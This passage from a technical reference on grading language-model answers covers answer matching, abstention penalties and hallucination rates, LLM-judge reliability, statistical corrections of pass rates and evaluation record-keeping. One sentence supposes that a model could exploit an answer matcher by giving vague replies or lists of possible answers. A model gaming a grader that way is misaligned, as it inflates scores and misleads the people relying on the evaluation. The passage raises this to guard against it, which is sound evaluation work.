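MATH answers are mostly numbers and formulas, which rules can already handle. For answers in words, Chandak and colleagues used MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, and two of them hand-graded replies from GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. They graded 800 MMLU-Pro replies, each to a different question, and all four models' replies to the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, 792 in total. They used web searches and calculators, and spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro question and five on each GPQA question.

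They also had to discard questions that make no sense without options, such as "Which of the following is correct?", and questions with several different right answers. This left 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond. On both sets, the best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and even the small Qwen3-4B came close. Judges without the reference agreed less well with the human graders, and multiple choice agreed least. More than 80% of the stronger judges' errors were accepting answers that the humans had marked wrong.

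The comparison favours matching somewhat, because the human graders were not specialists in most of the subjects and also graded by comparing each reply with the reference. If a reference was wrong, a matcher that enforced it would give the same grade as the humans, while a judge that detected the mistake would not. The study is good evidence that matchers apply a reference as people would, but weaker evidence that the replies they pass are true.

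Switching to free-form answers also changed the rankings of the 17 models that Chandak and colleagues compared, though not every change was statistically significant. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, and WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA Diamond. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose. Chandak and colleagues suggest, plausibly but without testing it, that companies had tuned these three for conversation. On the GPQA Diamond questions they kept, scores dropped by more than 20 points, and the best of these 2025 models got 60%.

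Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, even with DeepSeek v3 as the matcher. Models wrote longer replies when they had options. They usually tried to solve the problem first, and if their result was not on the list, they started again or went through the options one by one. On the entropy question, Gemma 3 27B calculated 2.88 joules per kelvin, found no such option and chose 3.2 as the nearest. (It had left out the gas's surroundings, whose change in entropy brings the total to 0.)

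The drawback is a narrower benchmark. Filtering removed more than half of the questions overall, and disproportionately many in law, psychology and history, where answers are less often unique. A model might also exploit the matcher by giving a vague reply or a list of possible answers. Chandak and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, because doing well only under matching would be suspicious.

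### When checking is easier than matching

If the task is to name an odd number and the reference is 7, the reply 9 is correct but does not mean the same as 7. A program that checks the remainder after dividing by 2 grades every reply correctly without a reference.

Chandak and colleagues give a less trivial example. A model must produce a network of points and lines in which the shortest route between two given points has a certain length. Many networks meet this condition, and a standard algorithm can quickly measure the shortest route in any of them. A matcher would need a stored copy of every valid network and would have to check whether the reply was one of these drawn differently, which can take far more computation than measuring the route.

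Answer matching is best when a correct answer is hard to find but easy to recognise by comparing it with the reference. When many answers are valid and a program can test for the required property, as with code, testing is better.

### Right, wrong or not attempted

How a benchmark scores a model for declining to answer determines whether the model gains by guessing. Plain accuracy gives 0 points for both an abstention and a wrong answer, so a guess can only help. Many benchmarks score models this way, and Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) argue in *AA-Omniscience* that this helps perpetuate hallucination, the confident invention of facts.

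SimpleQA's F-score weakens the incentive to guess but does not remove it. If a model attempts n of N questions and gets c right, the F-score simplifies to 2c / (n + N). One more guess, with probability p of being right, adds an average of 2p to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the expected score whenever p is more than half the current F-score. Claude Opus 4, with an F-score of 28.3%, would have gained on average from any guess with a better than 14% chance of being right.

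A benchmark can discourage guessing more strongly by subtracting points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses w points and an abstention scores 0. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − w(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is greater than w / (1 + w). A model should therefore answer when its probability of being right is above 50% if the penalty is 1 point, or above 75% if the penalty is 3 points.

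Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, chose a penalty of 1 for AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. A model that gets everything right scores 100, and one that gets as many wrong as right scores 0. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the dataset in October, removing questions that were public or had become too easy, fixing faulty ones and adding new ones.

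The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

This is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. The name could be misread as the share of all the model's answers that are wrong. The table shows how the two measures differ for four models in October and November 2026. It combines figures from the same page with those in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Entries marked "about" are calculated from the others, assuming that partial answers earn 0.

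| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48% | about 2% | 46 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | about 5% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | about 65% | about 17% | 48 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79% | about 12% | 67 | about 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest hallucination rate of the four and also the highest net score. It answered only about one question in eight wrongly, but it got so many right that few were left to decline. GPT-6.2 Astra, second to Fable 5.2 in accuracy, had a hallucination rate of 59% in November, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

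The rate can even get worse when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong, and declines 30. Its rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, it makes no new mistakes, but the rate rises to 20 out of 30, or 67%. A weak model can also get a low rate by declining almost everything. The rate is useful for measuring how a model behaves when it lacks the answer, but it should be reported alongside accuracy. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that, on the earlier version of the questions, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy.

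The ranking also depends on the penalty. With a penalty of 5 points per wrong answer, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 35 and Claude Fable 5.2 about 19. A penalty of 1 suits someone who can easily check an answer, and a much larger one suits someone who will act on it without checking, for instance by taking a medicine.

### Scoring long answers point by point

A single verdict suits a date or a name better than an essay, which can be partly right. For longer answers, graders often use a *rubric*, a list of points to check separately. *BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to grade answers to written questions from the entrance exams of two leading Brazilian universities. The universities publish the answers they expect but no marking scheme that software can use, so a language model, Sabiá-4, splits each expected answer into yes-or-no criteria and then checks the replies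 against them. A reply that meets m of k criteria scores 10 × m / k.

One question is what ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, does in muscle contraction. The expected answer is that it provides the energy to separate the cross-bridges between two proteins, actin and myosin. Sabiá-4 turned this into three criteria. The reply must say that ATP supplies energy, say that the cross-bridges separate, and name actin and myosin. A reply that omits the separation but meets the other two criteria scores 10 × 2/3, or 6.67, which seems fair.

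Another reply might cover the energy and the proteins but claim that ATP locks the proteins together permanently. It would meet the same two criteria and get the same 6.67, although it would mislead a student. The rubric lists what a good answer contains, so a false statement lowers the score only if it contradicts one of the listed points.

Artificial Analysis runs its own version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers. Three judges mark each document criterion by criterion, and a further check compares it with the source documents. A document that meets every criterion but contains a material fabrication gets no credit. This suits legal work, where one invented precedent can lose a case, but a single false alarm from the checker can reduce a good document's score to zero.

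## How accurate are automatic graders, and can their errors be corrected?

A grader can fail a right answer or pass a wrong one, and its overall accuracy doesn't show which it does more often. Researchers therefore measure *sensitivity*, the share of right answers that the grader passes, and *specificity*, the share of wrong answers that it fails. To do this, they need a set of answers whose correctness has been established without relying on the grader.

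### With and without the reference

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested graders on questions about perovskites, a family of crystals used in solar cells. They used 45,441 records of experimental cells to calculate the answers to 755 questions. Some questions asked for a figure from one paper, and others asked for a median or a trend across hundreds of papers. Six systems answered every question, which gave 4,530 replies. All six used the same language model, but one answered from memory, four searched the text of papers, and one could also query the database. A program compared the replies with the calculated answers and marked 20.4% of the replies correct.

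Three language models then graded the same replies under three conditions. The table gives their agreement with the program as Cohen's kappa.

| Judge | Question and reply only | With the material the system retrieved | With the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.557 | 0.576 | 0.982 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.087 | 0.226 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.112 | 0.248 | 0.621 |

Claude passed 0.1% of the wrong replies and failed 2.3% of the right ones when it had the reference, compared with 11.1% and 30.7% when it didn't. The retrieved passages barely helped, mainly because eight passages can't confirm a median taken over hundreds of papers. But even when the question was about a single paper, Claude passed 30% of the wrong replies with the passages. A paper usually reports several cells, so a reply can quote the efficiency of a comparison cell when the question is about the best one.

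Claude received the same answer and tolerance rule that the program used, so the 0.982 measures only how well it applies a reference. (Han and colleagues found that six of the calculated answers rested on suspiciously high efficiencies, several of them from papers on indoor lighting. Leaving these questions out hardly changed the results.)

Some judges are unreliable even with a reference. Qwen3-14B, when given one, rejected 16.6% of the right replies and accepted 10.3% of the wrong ones. Much smaller models matched answers well on the MATH problems, but here the judge had to find a claim in several sentences and check whether it was within a tolerance.

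A judge can also get the overall score right while misgrading many individual replies. With the retrieved passages, Claude's grades put the six systems' combined accuracy at 20.8%, almost exactly the true figure. It failed a third of the correct replies, which lowered the score by about 7 points, and passed enough wrong ones to raise it by about the same amount. The weaker judges' errors didn't cancel out in this way. Without the reference, both Qwen models ranked the system that worked from memory first, although it got only 4.2% of the questions right. Qwen3-8B passed 91.3% of that system's wrong replies.

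### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A judge that receives a reference may still ignore it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing correct references with wrong ones. For each question, they wrote one reply that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement, giving four pairings of reply and reference. One question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference is the tiger Shere Khan, and the replacement is Bing Russell, an American actor whose name was picked at random from those in the dataset.

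| Reference | Reply | Verdict that follows the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Pass |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Fail |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Fail |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Pass |

The accuracy gap is the judge's accuracy on the first two pairings minus its accuracy on the last two. A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of zero.

On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when random replacements were used as the reference answers, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. When the reference was a replacement, GPT-4o correctly failed 85.5% of the replies that gave the original answer, but it passed only 14.0% of the replies that matched the replacement. It failed most replies whether or not they matched the reference, and a grader that failed every reply would have scored 50%.

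The gap seems to arise when the reference conflicts with the judge's own answer. When Lee, Hwang and colleagues used the judge's own mistaken answer as the replacement, the gap almost disappeared, so the judges could follow a wrong reference if it matched their own answer. Plausible replacements also did less harm than random ones, though they still lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ to 77.1%. Larger models were not consistently better. Instructing GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its gap from 48.7 to 34.1 points, while instructing it to reason step by step raised the gap to 66.2. In the Mowgli case, the judge wrote in its reasoning that the reference was incorrect and that the reply repeated the error, and it marked the reply wrong. But the version of Qwen3-30B trained to reason had a gap of 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version.

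A judge may grade answers wrongly when the reference is newer than its knowledge. For example, if a country replaces a long-serving prime minister after the judge's training ends and the dataset's makers update the reference, a judge like GPT-4o might fail a model that correctly names the new one. The SciQ results suggest that it would seldom pass the old name, so its errors would mostly lower the scores of models with the most recent knowledge. However, Lee, Hwang and colleagues found small gaps on questions whose answers change quickly, perhaps because the judges are less confident about such facts. The risk is probably greatest for facts that stayed the same for years and then changed.

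However, all the replacement references in the experiment were false, so a judge that marked "Bing Russell" wrong was right about *The Jungle Book*. Some real references are false too. If the aim is to learn how often a model is right, a judge that overrides a faulty reference makes the score more accurate. Lee, Hwang and colleagues hold that a judge should follow the reference even when it conflicts with what the judge has learned, and there is a good practical reason for this. A judge can only override references on subjects it has learned about, and it does so without flagging the change. The score then depends on the judge's training as well as the dataset, and two teams with different judges can get different scores for the same replies. It would be safer for the judge to grade by the reference and separately flag any that seem wrong for a person to check.

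### Sorting grader errors from faulty references

When a grader disagrees with a human label, the label may be wrong. Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) investigated this in *AutoVerifier* after building a grader that combines rules with a language model. They ran an early version on 5,000 labelled replies, grouped its recurring errors and had another model propose a rule for each group. They turned a proposed rule into code only if it caused no new errors on any of the 5,000 replies.

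One such rule covers missing units. It accepts a reply of 6.79 when the reference is 6.79 Nm, provided the question asked for newton metres. When no rule clearly applies, GPT-5.4-Mini grades the reply using the reference.

Exact match agreed with the labels 57% of the time on average across four collections containing 8,295 labelled replies. MATH-Verify agreed 66% of the time on this broader mix, GPT-5.4-Mini alone 91.0%, and the combined grader 93.1%.

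Zhao and colleagues then reviewed 20 of the remaining disagreements from each collection by hand. Only 27 of the 80 were clear grader errors. The other 53 involved a doubtful label or reference, an ambiguous question or more than one valid answer. For example, whether 1 + 3.14 matches 1 + π depends on whether the answer must be exact or can be a practical estimate.

If the same proportions held for all the disagreements, the grader's real error rate would be about 2.4%, not the 7% measured against the labels. This estimate is rough because the reviewers had developed the grader themselves and looked only at disagreements, so they could not find replies that both the grader and the label got wrong. Still, on collections like these, a grader that gains another two or three points may just be getting better at reproducing the labellers' choices.

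### Correcting a pass rate

If researchers know an automatic grader's sensitivity and specificity, they can estimate the true share of right answers from the share it marks right. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) provide suitable figures in *Beyond Case Law*. They collected questions about fire-safety regulations sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency and used the agency's replies as references. GPT-4o graded the models' answers, and two of the researchers graded GPT-4o's own answers by hand, using the references and the relevant regulations. The two agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88.

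| | Humans: right | Humans: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passed | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge failed | 10.8% | 27.1% |

Of every 100 answers, the humans considered 72.0 right, and the judge passed 61.2 of these, a sensitivity of 85%. They considered the other 28.0 wrong, and the judge failed 27.1 of these, a specificity of 96.8%. GPT-4o was too strict with its own output, although models often favour theirs. Some of the agency's replies were brief, and the judge tended to fail answers that gave more detail. It also failed some correct answers that were less specific than the reference.

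Now suppose the same judge passes 70% of the answers on a new test. Call this observed pass rate p, and call the true share of right answers t. The judge passes most of the right answers and a few of the wrong ones:

p = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain t gives

p = t × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for t gives

t = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

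With these figures, t is (0.70 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.668 / 0.818, or about 82%. As a check, the judge passed 62.1% of the original answers, and the formula converts that back to 72%.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recommend it for language models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They point out that raw pass rates overstate the accuracy of weak models and understate that of strong ones, because a weak model gives the judge more wrong answers to pass by mistake and a strong one gives it more right answers to fail. The fire-safety judge's two kinds of error cancel out when about 18% of the answers are right, so its pass rate understates the accuracy of any model better than that. Its errors also shrink every difference between models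 to 0.818 of its true size, so a true difference of 10 points is measured as 8.2.

Impossible results from the formula are informative. A judge with a sensitivity of 85% should not pass much more than 85% of the answers, even if all are right. If it passed 90% of the answers in a large test, the corrected figure would be 106%, a sign that the judge is more lenient on the new answers than it was on the labelled ones.

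"True" here means what the human graders would have decided. Chae and colleagues' two graders were not legal specialists and relied partly on the agency's replies, so the correction would not correct for any errors in those replies.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another correction needs neither sensitivity nor specificity. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare with the older formula, subtracts the judge's average error. Count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. The judge's error on an answer is its verdict minus the human one, which is −1 for a right answer that it failed, 1 for a wrong answer that it passed, and 0 otherwise. If the judge's average error on the new test is the same as on the labelled sample, then

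p = t + average error, and so t = p − average error

On the fire-safety answers, the average error is 0.9% − 10.8%, or −9.9 points. Subtracting it from 70% gives 79.9%.

The two corrections give 82% and 80% because they assume different things stay the same between the labelled sample and the new test. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the judge again lowers the pass rate by 9.9 points. But this judge's errors are mostly right answers marked wrong, so it lowers the pass rate more on a test with more right answers. If 82% of the new answers are right, failing 15% of those lowers the pass rate by about 12 points, and passing 3% of the wrong ones raises it by about half a point, for a net loss of nearly 12 points. The formula with sensitivity and specificity takes this into account.

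Which result to trust depends on whether the new answers come from the same population as the labelled ones. If they do, the share of right answers should be similar in both sets, and so should the judge's pass rate. Here the pass rates were 62.1% and 70%. If the test and the labelled sample are both large, this difference is evidence that the populations differ. In that case 82% is the better estimate, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both sets.

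Lee, Zeng and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation. They kept the judge's error rates and the test's share of right answers (50%) fixed, and varied the share of right answers in the labelled sample from 25% to 75%. Only the formula that uses sensitivity and specificity stayed unbiased across that range. For a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, prediction-powered inference would be off by 10 percentage points when the labelled sample had 25% or 75% right answers.

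### How precise is the corrected figure?

Both corrections rest on two samples, so a confidence interval has to allow for chance in each. Let n be the number of answers on the new test and m the number of human-labelled answers, of which m₁ are right and m₀ are wrong. For prediction-powered inference, the variance of the estimate is

p(1 − p)/n + (variance of the judge's errors)/m

and the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. For the formula with sensitivity and specificity, the variance is approximately

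[p(1 − p)/n + t² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁ + (1 − t)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Lee, Zeng and colleagues add small adjustments for when few labels are available. In their simulations, the resulting intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals calculated from the raw pass rate, as if the judge were perfect, almost never did.

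Chae and colleagues do not report how many answers they labelled. If they labelled 200 and the new test has 1,000 answers, prediction-powered inference gives an interval from about 75% to 85%, and the other formula gives one from about 75% to 89%. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the other formula for large samples from a single population. Its narrower interval is misleading if the labelled answers and the new test come from different populations, because the calculation doesn't allow for that difference.

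Most of the uncertainty in the wider interval comes from the estimate of sensitivity, which is based on 144 right answers, so labelling more right answers would narrow the interval most. Researchers can deliberately label extra right answers because this formula doesn't require the labelled sample to have the same mix of right and wrong answers as the test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give a procedure that starts with about ten labelled answers of each kind and then calculates how to divide the rest of the labelling budget.

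The 200 human labels could instead be used to grade answers from the new test, without a judge. If 82% of the answers are right, the margin of error is about 5.4 points either way, compared with about 7 for the formula that uses sensitivity and specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that when sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for that formula to beat human labels alone, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of answers. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two replies, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

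The best use of the labels is usually to combine them with the judge's verdicts on the same test. A tuned version of prediction-powered inference, called PPI++, does this with a weight λ:

t = human pass rate on the labelled answers + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other answers − judge's pass rate on the labelled answers)

Setting λ to 0 removes the judge's influence, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones. In this example it is about 0.5, which reduces the margin to about 4.2 points. With the judge's 1,000 extra verdicts, the 200 human labels are as informative as roughly 330 human labels alone.

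### When the grader treats models differently

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that estimates can be badly wrong when a judge's sensitivity and specificity are measured on one model's answers and applied to other models. People reuse these measurements because human labels are expensive. The paper compares Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, using two other models as judges. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The table shows the estimates of Gemma's lead, in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

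| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| One sensitivity and specificity for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Separate sensitivity and specificity | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

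The raw pass rates put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made its apparent lead about two to three times as large. The algebra explains why. When both models get the same sensitivity and specificity, subtracting one corrected score from the other leaves

difference in pass rates / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often. Dividing by a number between 0 and 1 enlarges the difference between two models' scores but doesn't change its sign, so applying the same correction to both models cannot fix a comparison that ranks them in the wrong order.

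Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3's answers than Qwen 2.5's. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma 3, where it passed too many wrong answers and failed too many right ones. Correcting each model's score separately removed the confident error but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ picked the right model, because it relies mostly on the human labels when the judge is poor, but it estimated the lead at about three times its true size.

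Fiedler recommends labelling some of each model's answers and comparing the two values of J before sharing a correction. This check would have revealed the problem in the biology case, but it can miss smaller ones. On the mathematics questions, where the two models were almost tied, the values of J did not clearly differ for either judge. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 between 6 and 9 points behind, with intervals that excluded a tie.

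The perovskite study contains an even larger distortion, in a single score. Without the reference, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 6% to 11% of the wrong replies from the systems that searched text, but 46.6% of those from the system that queried the database. Han and colleagues suggest that errors in a summary of database results are especially hard to spot. Claude's grades gave this system an accuracy of 66.4%, but its true accuracy was 52.6%. Correcting the 66.4% with Claude's average sensitivity and specificity across all six systems would raise it to 95%.

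When Claude could see the database queries and their results, it caught some of the faults, such as a query that calculated a mean instead of the requested median. It still passed 26.0% of the wrong replies, compared with 0.8% when it had the reference answer.

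## What must an evaluation dashboard record and show?

Dashboard readers usually want to know which items a model failed and why, which settings and dataset version produced the score, and whether one model's lead over another is larger than chance would explain. Answering these questions requires a record of every answer. Han and colleagues could show that Claude was too lenient with one perovskite system because they had all 4,530 replies and the verdict on each, which six average scores would not have revealed. The evaluation software has to save each answer during the run, because providers change and withdraw models, and a later run may not give the same answers.

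### A record for each answer

The table shows what such a record could contain for the question about UN Volunteers. The question, the two figures and the verdict come from the example at the start of this reference, and the other details are made up.

| Stored | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Item and dataset version | UN Volunteers question, SimpleQA as first released | Separates scores from before and after a correction |
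| Reference answer | 8,282 | Lets readers check the reference |
| Full prompt | The question and all instructions | Shows whether the wording caused the failure |
| Model, provider and settings | Exact version, developer's API, temperature 1, at most 1,000 tokens, no search | Lets others repeat the run |
| Run number | 1 of 3 | Shows how much the answers vary |
| Raw output | A full sentence giving 8,333 volunteers | Allows grading again later |
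| Extracted answer | 8,333 | Exposes mistakes in reading the reply |
| Grader and version | LLM judge with OpenAI's original instructions | Separates changes in the grader from changes in the model |
| Verdict and explanation | Incorrect, because the numbers differ | Helps find grader errors |
| Cost and errors | $0.002, no errors | Separates wrong answers from technical failures |

*Temperature* controls how random a model's output is, and a *token* is a word or part of one. For an agent, a model that uses tools and acts in steps, the record must also include the whole transcript.

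The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) makes Inspect, an open-source program for running evaluations. On the *Log Viewer* page of Inspect's documentation, the institute advises developers to save the extracted answer and the text it came from along with the verdict. In the Taiwanese examination tests, for example, a stored "W" would immediately show that the software had misread the reply.

A model's name is not enough to identify it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes problems found while testing agents for HAL, a leaderboard run from Princeton University. One provider, Together AI, switched to a newer version of DeepSeek R1 but kept the name customers used to request it. The service OpenRouter could by default answer one request with a copy of a model whose weights were stored at 4-bit precision and the next with an 8-bit copy. The paper also reports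 that when a provider refused requests because an agent had sent too many, the agent was marked wrong if it didn't retry.

An agent's scaffold can affect its score even more. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety reports that GPT-5.4 mini scored 38.3% and GPT-5.4 nano 37.4% on a set of programming tasks with a plain command-line scaffold. With OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, they scored 50.7% and 52.1%. The scaffold made far more difference than the choice between the two models.

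Costs vary more than scores. On a web-browsing test listed on Princeton University's *HAL* page, GPT-5 scored 42.3% with one scaffold for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% with a different scaffold for $1,577.

### Grading stored answers again

After Haas and colleagues widened the reference to a range, the reply of 8,333 counted as correct. A grader can apply a new reference to a stored reply without running the model again. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* explains that Inspect can grade a saved log as a separate step, which saves time and money. If the grader is a language model, running it still costs money. Regrading also runs code named in the log, so UK AISI's *inspect score* page advises regrading only logs from a trusted source.

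If the dataset's makers correct a reference answer, the dashboard should store the new verdict next to the old one, with the dataset and grader versions, so that readers don't mistake the correction for an improvement in the model. If the makers delete an item, the software can recalculate the average without it. But if they reword a question, the model has to run again because its old reply answered a different question.

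Regrading can also help explain a change in score. Anthropic did not say how much of Claude Opus 4.5's rise from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench came from the new scaffold. According to the HAL page, the model with the new scaffold scored 77.8% under the automatic grader and 95.5% after people corrected some of the grades. So the scaffold added about 36 points and the regrading about 18. Regrading the original run first might have given a different split, because the grader may have rejected more or fewer good answers there.

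### Every Eval Ever

The program that runs a model on a benchmark and grades it is called a *harness*, and each harness saves results in its own format. Harnesses can also disagree about the score. Meta's LLaMA 65B got 63.7% on MMLU with HELM, a harness from Stanford, and 48.8% with lm-eval-harness, from the research group EleutherAI. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, use this case to argue for a common format, which they designed with feedback from about 150 researchers. A record in this format has five blocks:

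- *Source*: who ran the evaluation, whether they also developed the model, and whether the result comes from a run or from a published page.
- *Model*: which model it was, and which provider or local software ran it.
- *Configuration*: settings such as temperature and the maximum length of a reply.
- *Results*: the score, its uncertainty and how to read it. A score of 0.31 may be good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, and bad on a test of coding.
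- *Instance-level data*: an optional second file with the prompt, reply, reference and score for each item, and the tool calls if the model is an agent.

Few fields are required, because a stricter format would exclude most existing results. If a setting is unknown, the record lists it as missing instead of using a default value.

Converters translate the output of HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect. The HELM converter takes the settings from one file, the prompts and replies from another and the scores from a third. The lm-eval-harness converter can include individual answers only if the person who ran the evaluation saved them. If it finds no numerical score for an answer, it enters a 0 and marks the answer incorrect, so anyone studying failures in these records should check that the model really failed.

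Nobody can edit a record once the project has accepted it. A correction becomes a new record, with a link from the old one, so earlier analyses remain reproducible. Both LLaMA scores stay in the database, and readers can see that they came from different harnesses. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models.

Batzner and colleagues tested the format by rerunning three older models on 14 HELM benchmarks and comparing each answer's score with the one HELM had published. On one benchmark, which asks whether two product listings describe the same item, both runs had 1,000 questions with the same ID numbers, but none of the questions were the same. An update to a common data-processing library had changed the order of the rows from which HELM drew its sample. Batzner and colleagues noticed because they matched questions by a *hash*, a short code computed from the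 text of the prompt and reference, which changes if the text does.

On a reasoning benchmark, the published replies of a model called Pythia were all empty and scored 0 because the model began each reply with a line break, which HELM treated as the end of the answer. The new run used different software, and its replies weren't empty. The common format made the difference visible, but Batzner and colleagues had to go back to HELM's own files to find the cause.

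### What published results leave out

Most people won't read such records directly. Reuel, Chim and colleagues built a website that combines them with descriptions of the benchmarks and models (*Evaluation Cards*, 2026). It shows whether someone could repeat the evaluation, how fully the benchmark is documented, who reported the score, and whether results from different sources or settings agree. Researchers can see exactly which settings are missing, while other readers get a plain statement, for example that nobody has documented how the model was prompted.

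Reuel and colleagues applied these checks to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. The maximum reply length was missing for 95.6% and the temperature for 93.9%. Records for agents never included the setup and limits needed to repeat the run. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the recommended documentation.

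On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and developers supplied none. When a field is empty, the evaluator may still have given the setting in a paper's appendix that the collection software missed, but a reader who has only the database can't repeat the evaluation.

For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. This suggests that many published scores depend on who ran the test. However, the 5% threshold doesn't account for the number of questions, and a difference of that size could be due to chance on a small benchmark.

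### Is one model really better?

A dashboard should show a confidence interval with each average. If a model gets 140 of 200 questions right, its score is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 6 points either way. A second model that gets 122 right scores 61%, with an interval of about 7 points either way. The overlap between the intervals might suggest that the models could be equally good.

That conclusion ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. A *paired comparison* looks at each question separately. Questions that both models got right, or both got wrong, don't favour either model. Let b be the number that only model A got right, c the number that only model B got right, and n the total. Then

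A's lead = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

and the 95% interval is the lead plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The table shows two ways in which the models could have reached the same averages.

| | Mostly the same failures | Often different failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 110 | 86 |
| Only A right | 30 | 54 |
| Only B right | 12 | 36 |
| Both wrong | 48 | 24 |
| A's lead | 9 points | 9 points |
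| 95% interval for the lead | 2.8 to 15.2 | −0.2 to 18.2 |
| Probability of a lead this large by chance | 0.8% | 7% |

The averages are identical in both cases, but the evidence that A is better is good in one and only weak in the other. A dashboard that stores only averages can't show this difference.

The probabilities in the last row come from a *randomisation test*. If the models were equally good, swapping their scores on any question would make no difference on average. The software can therefore randomly swap the scores on each question, repeat this thousands of times, and count how often the gap is at least as large as the observed one. With right-or-wrong scores, this is equivalent to tossing a coin for each question on which the models differ. In the first case, 42 tosses would split 30 to 12 or more unevenly about 0.8% of the time. The IBM tool described in *InspectorRAGet* (Fadnis,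 Patel and colleagues, 2025) includes this test, a plot of the two models' scores, and a way to open the items on which they differ most.

The software must match the questions correctly, preferably by their text. In the product-listing benchmark, matching by ID would have paired 1,000 unrelated questions. The calculation also assumes that the verdicts are right and that the questions are independent. A model may tend to get ten questions about one document right or wrong together, in which case they provide less evidence than ten unrelated questions.

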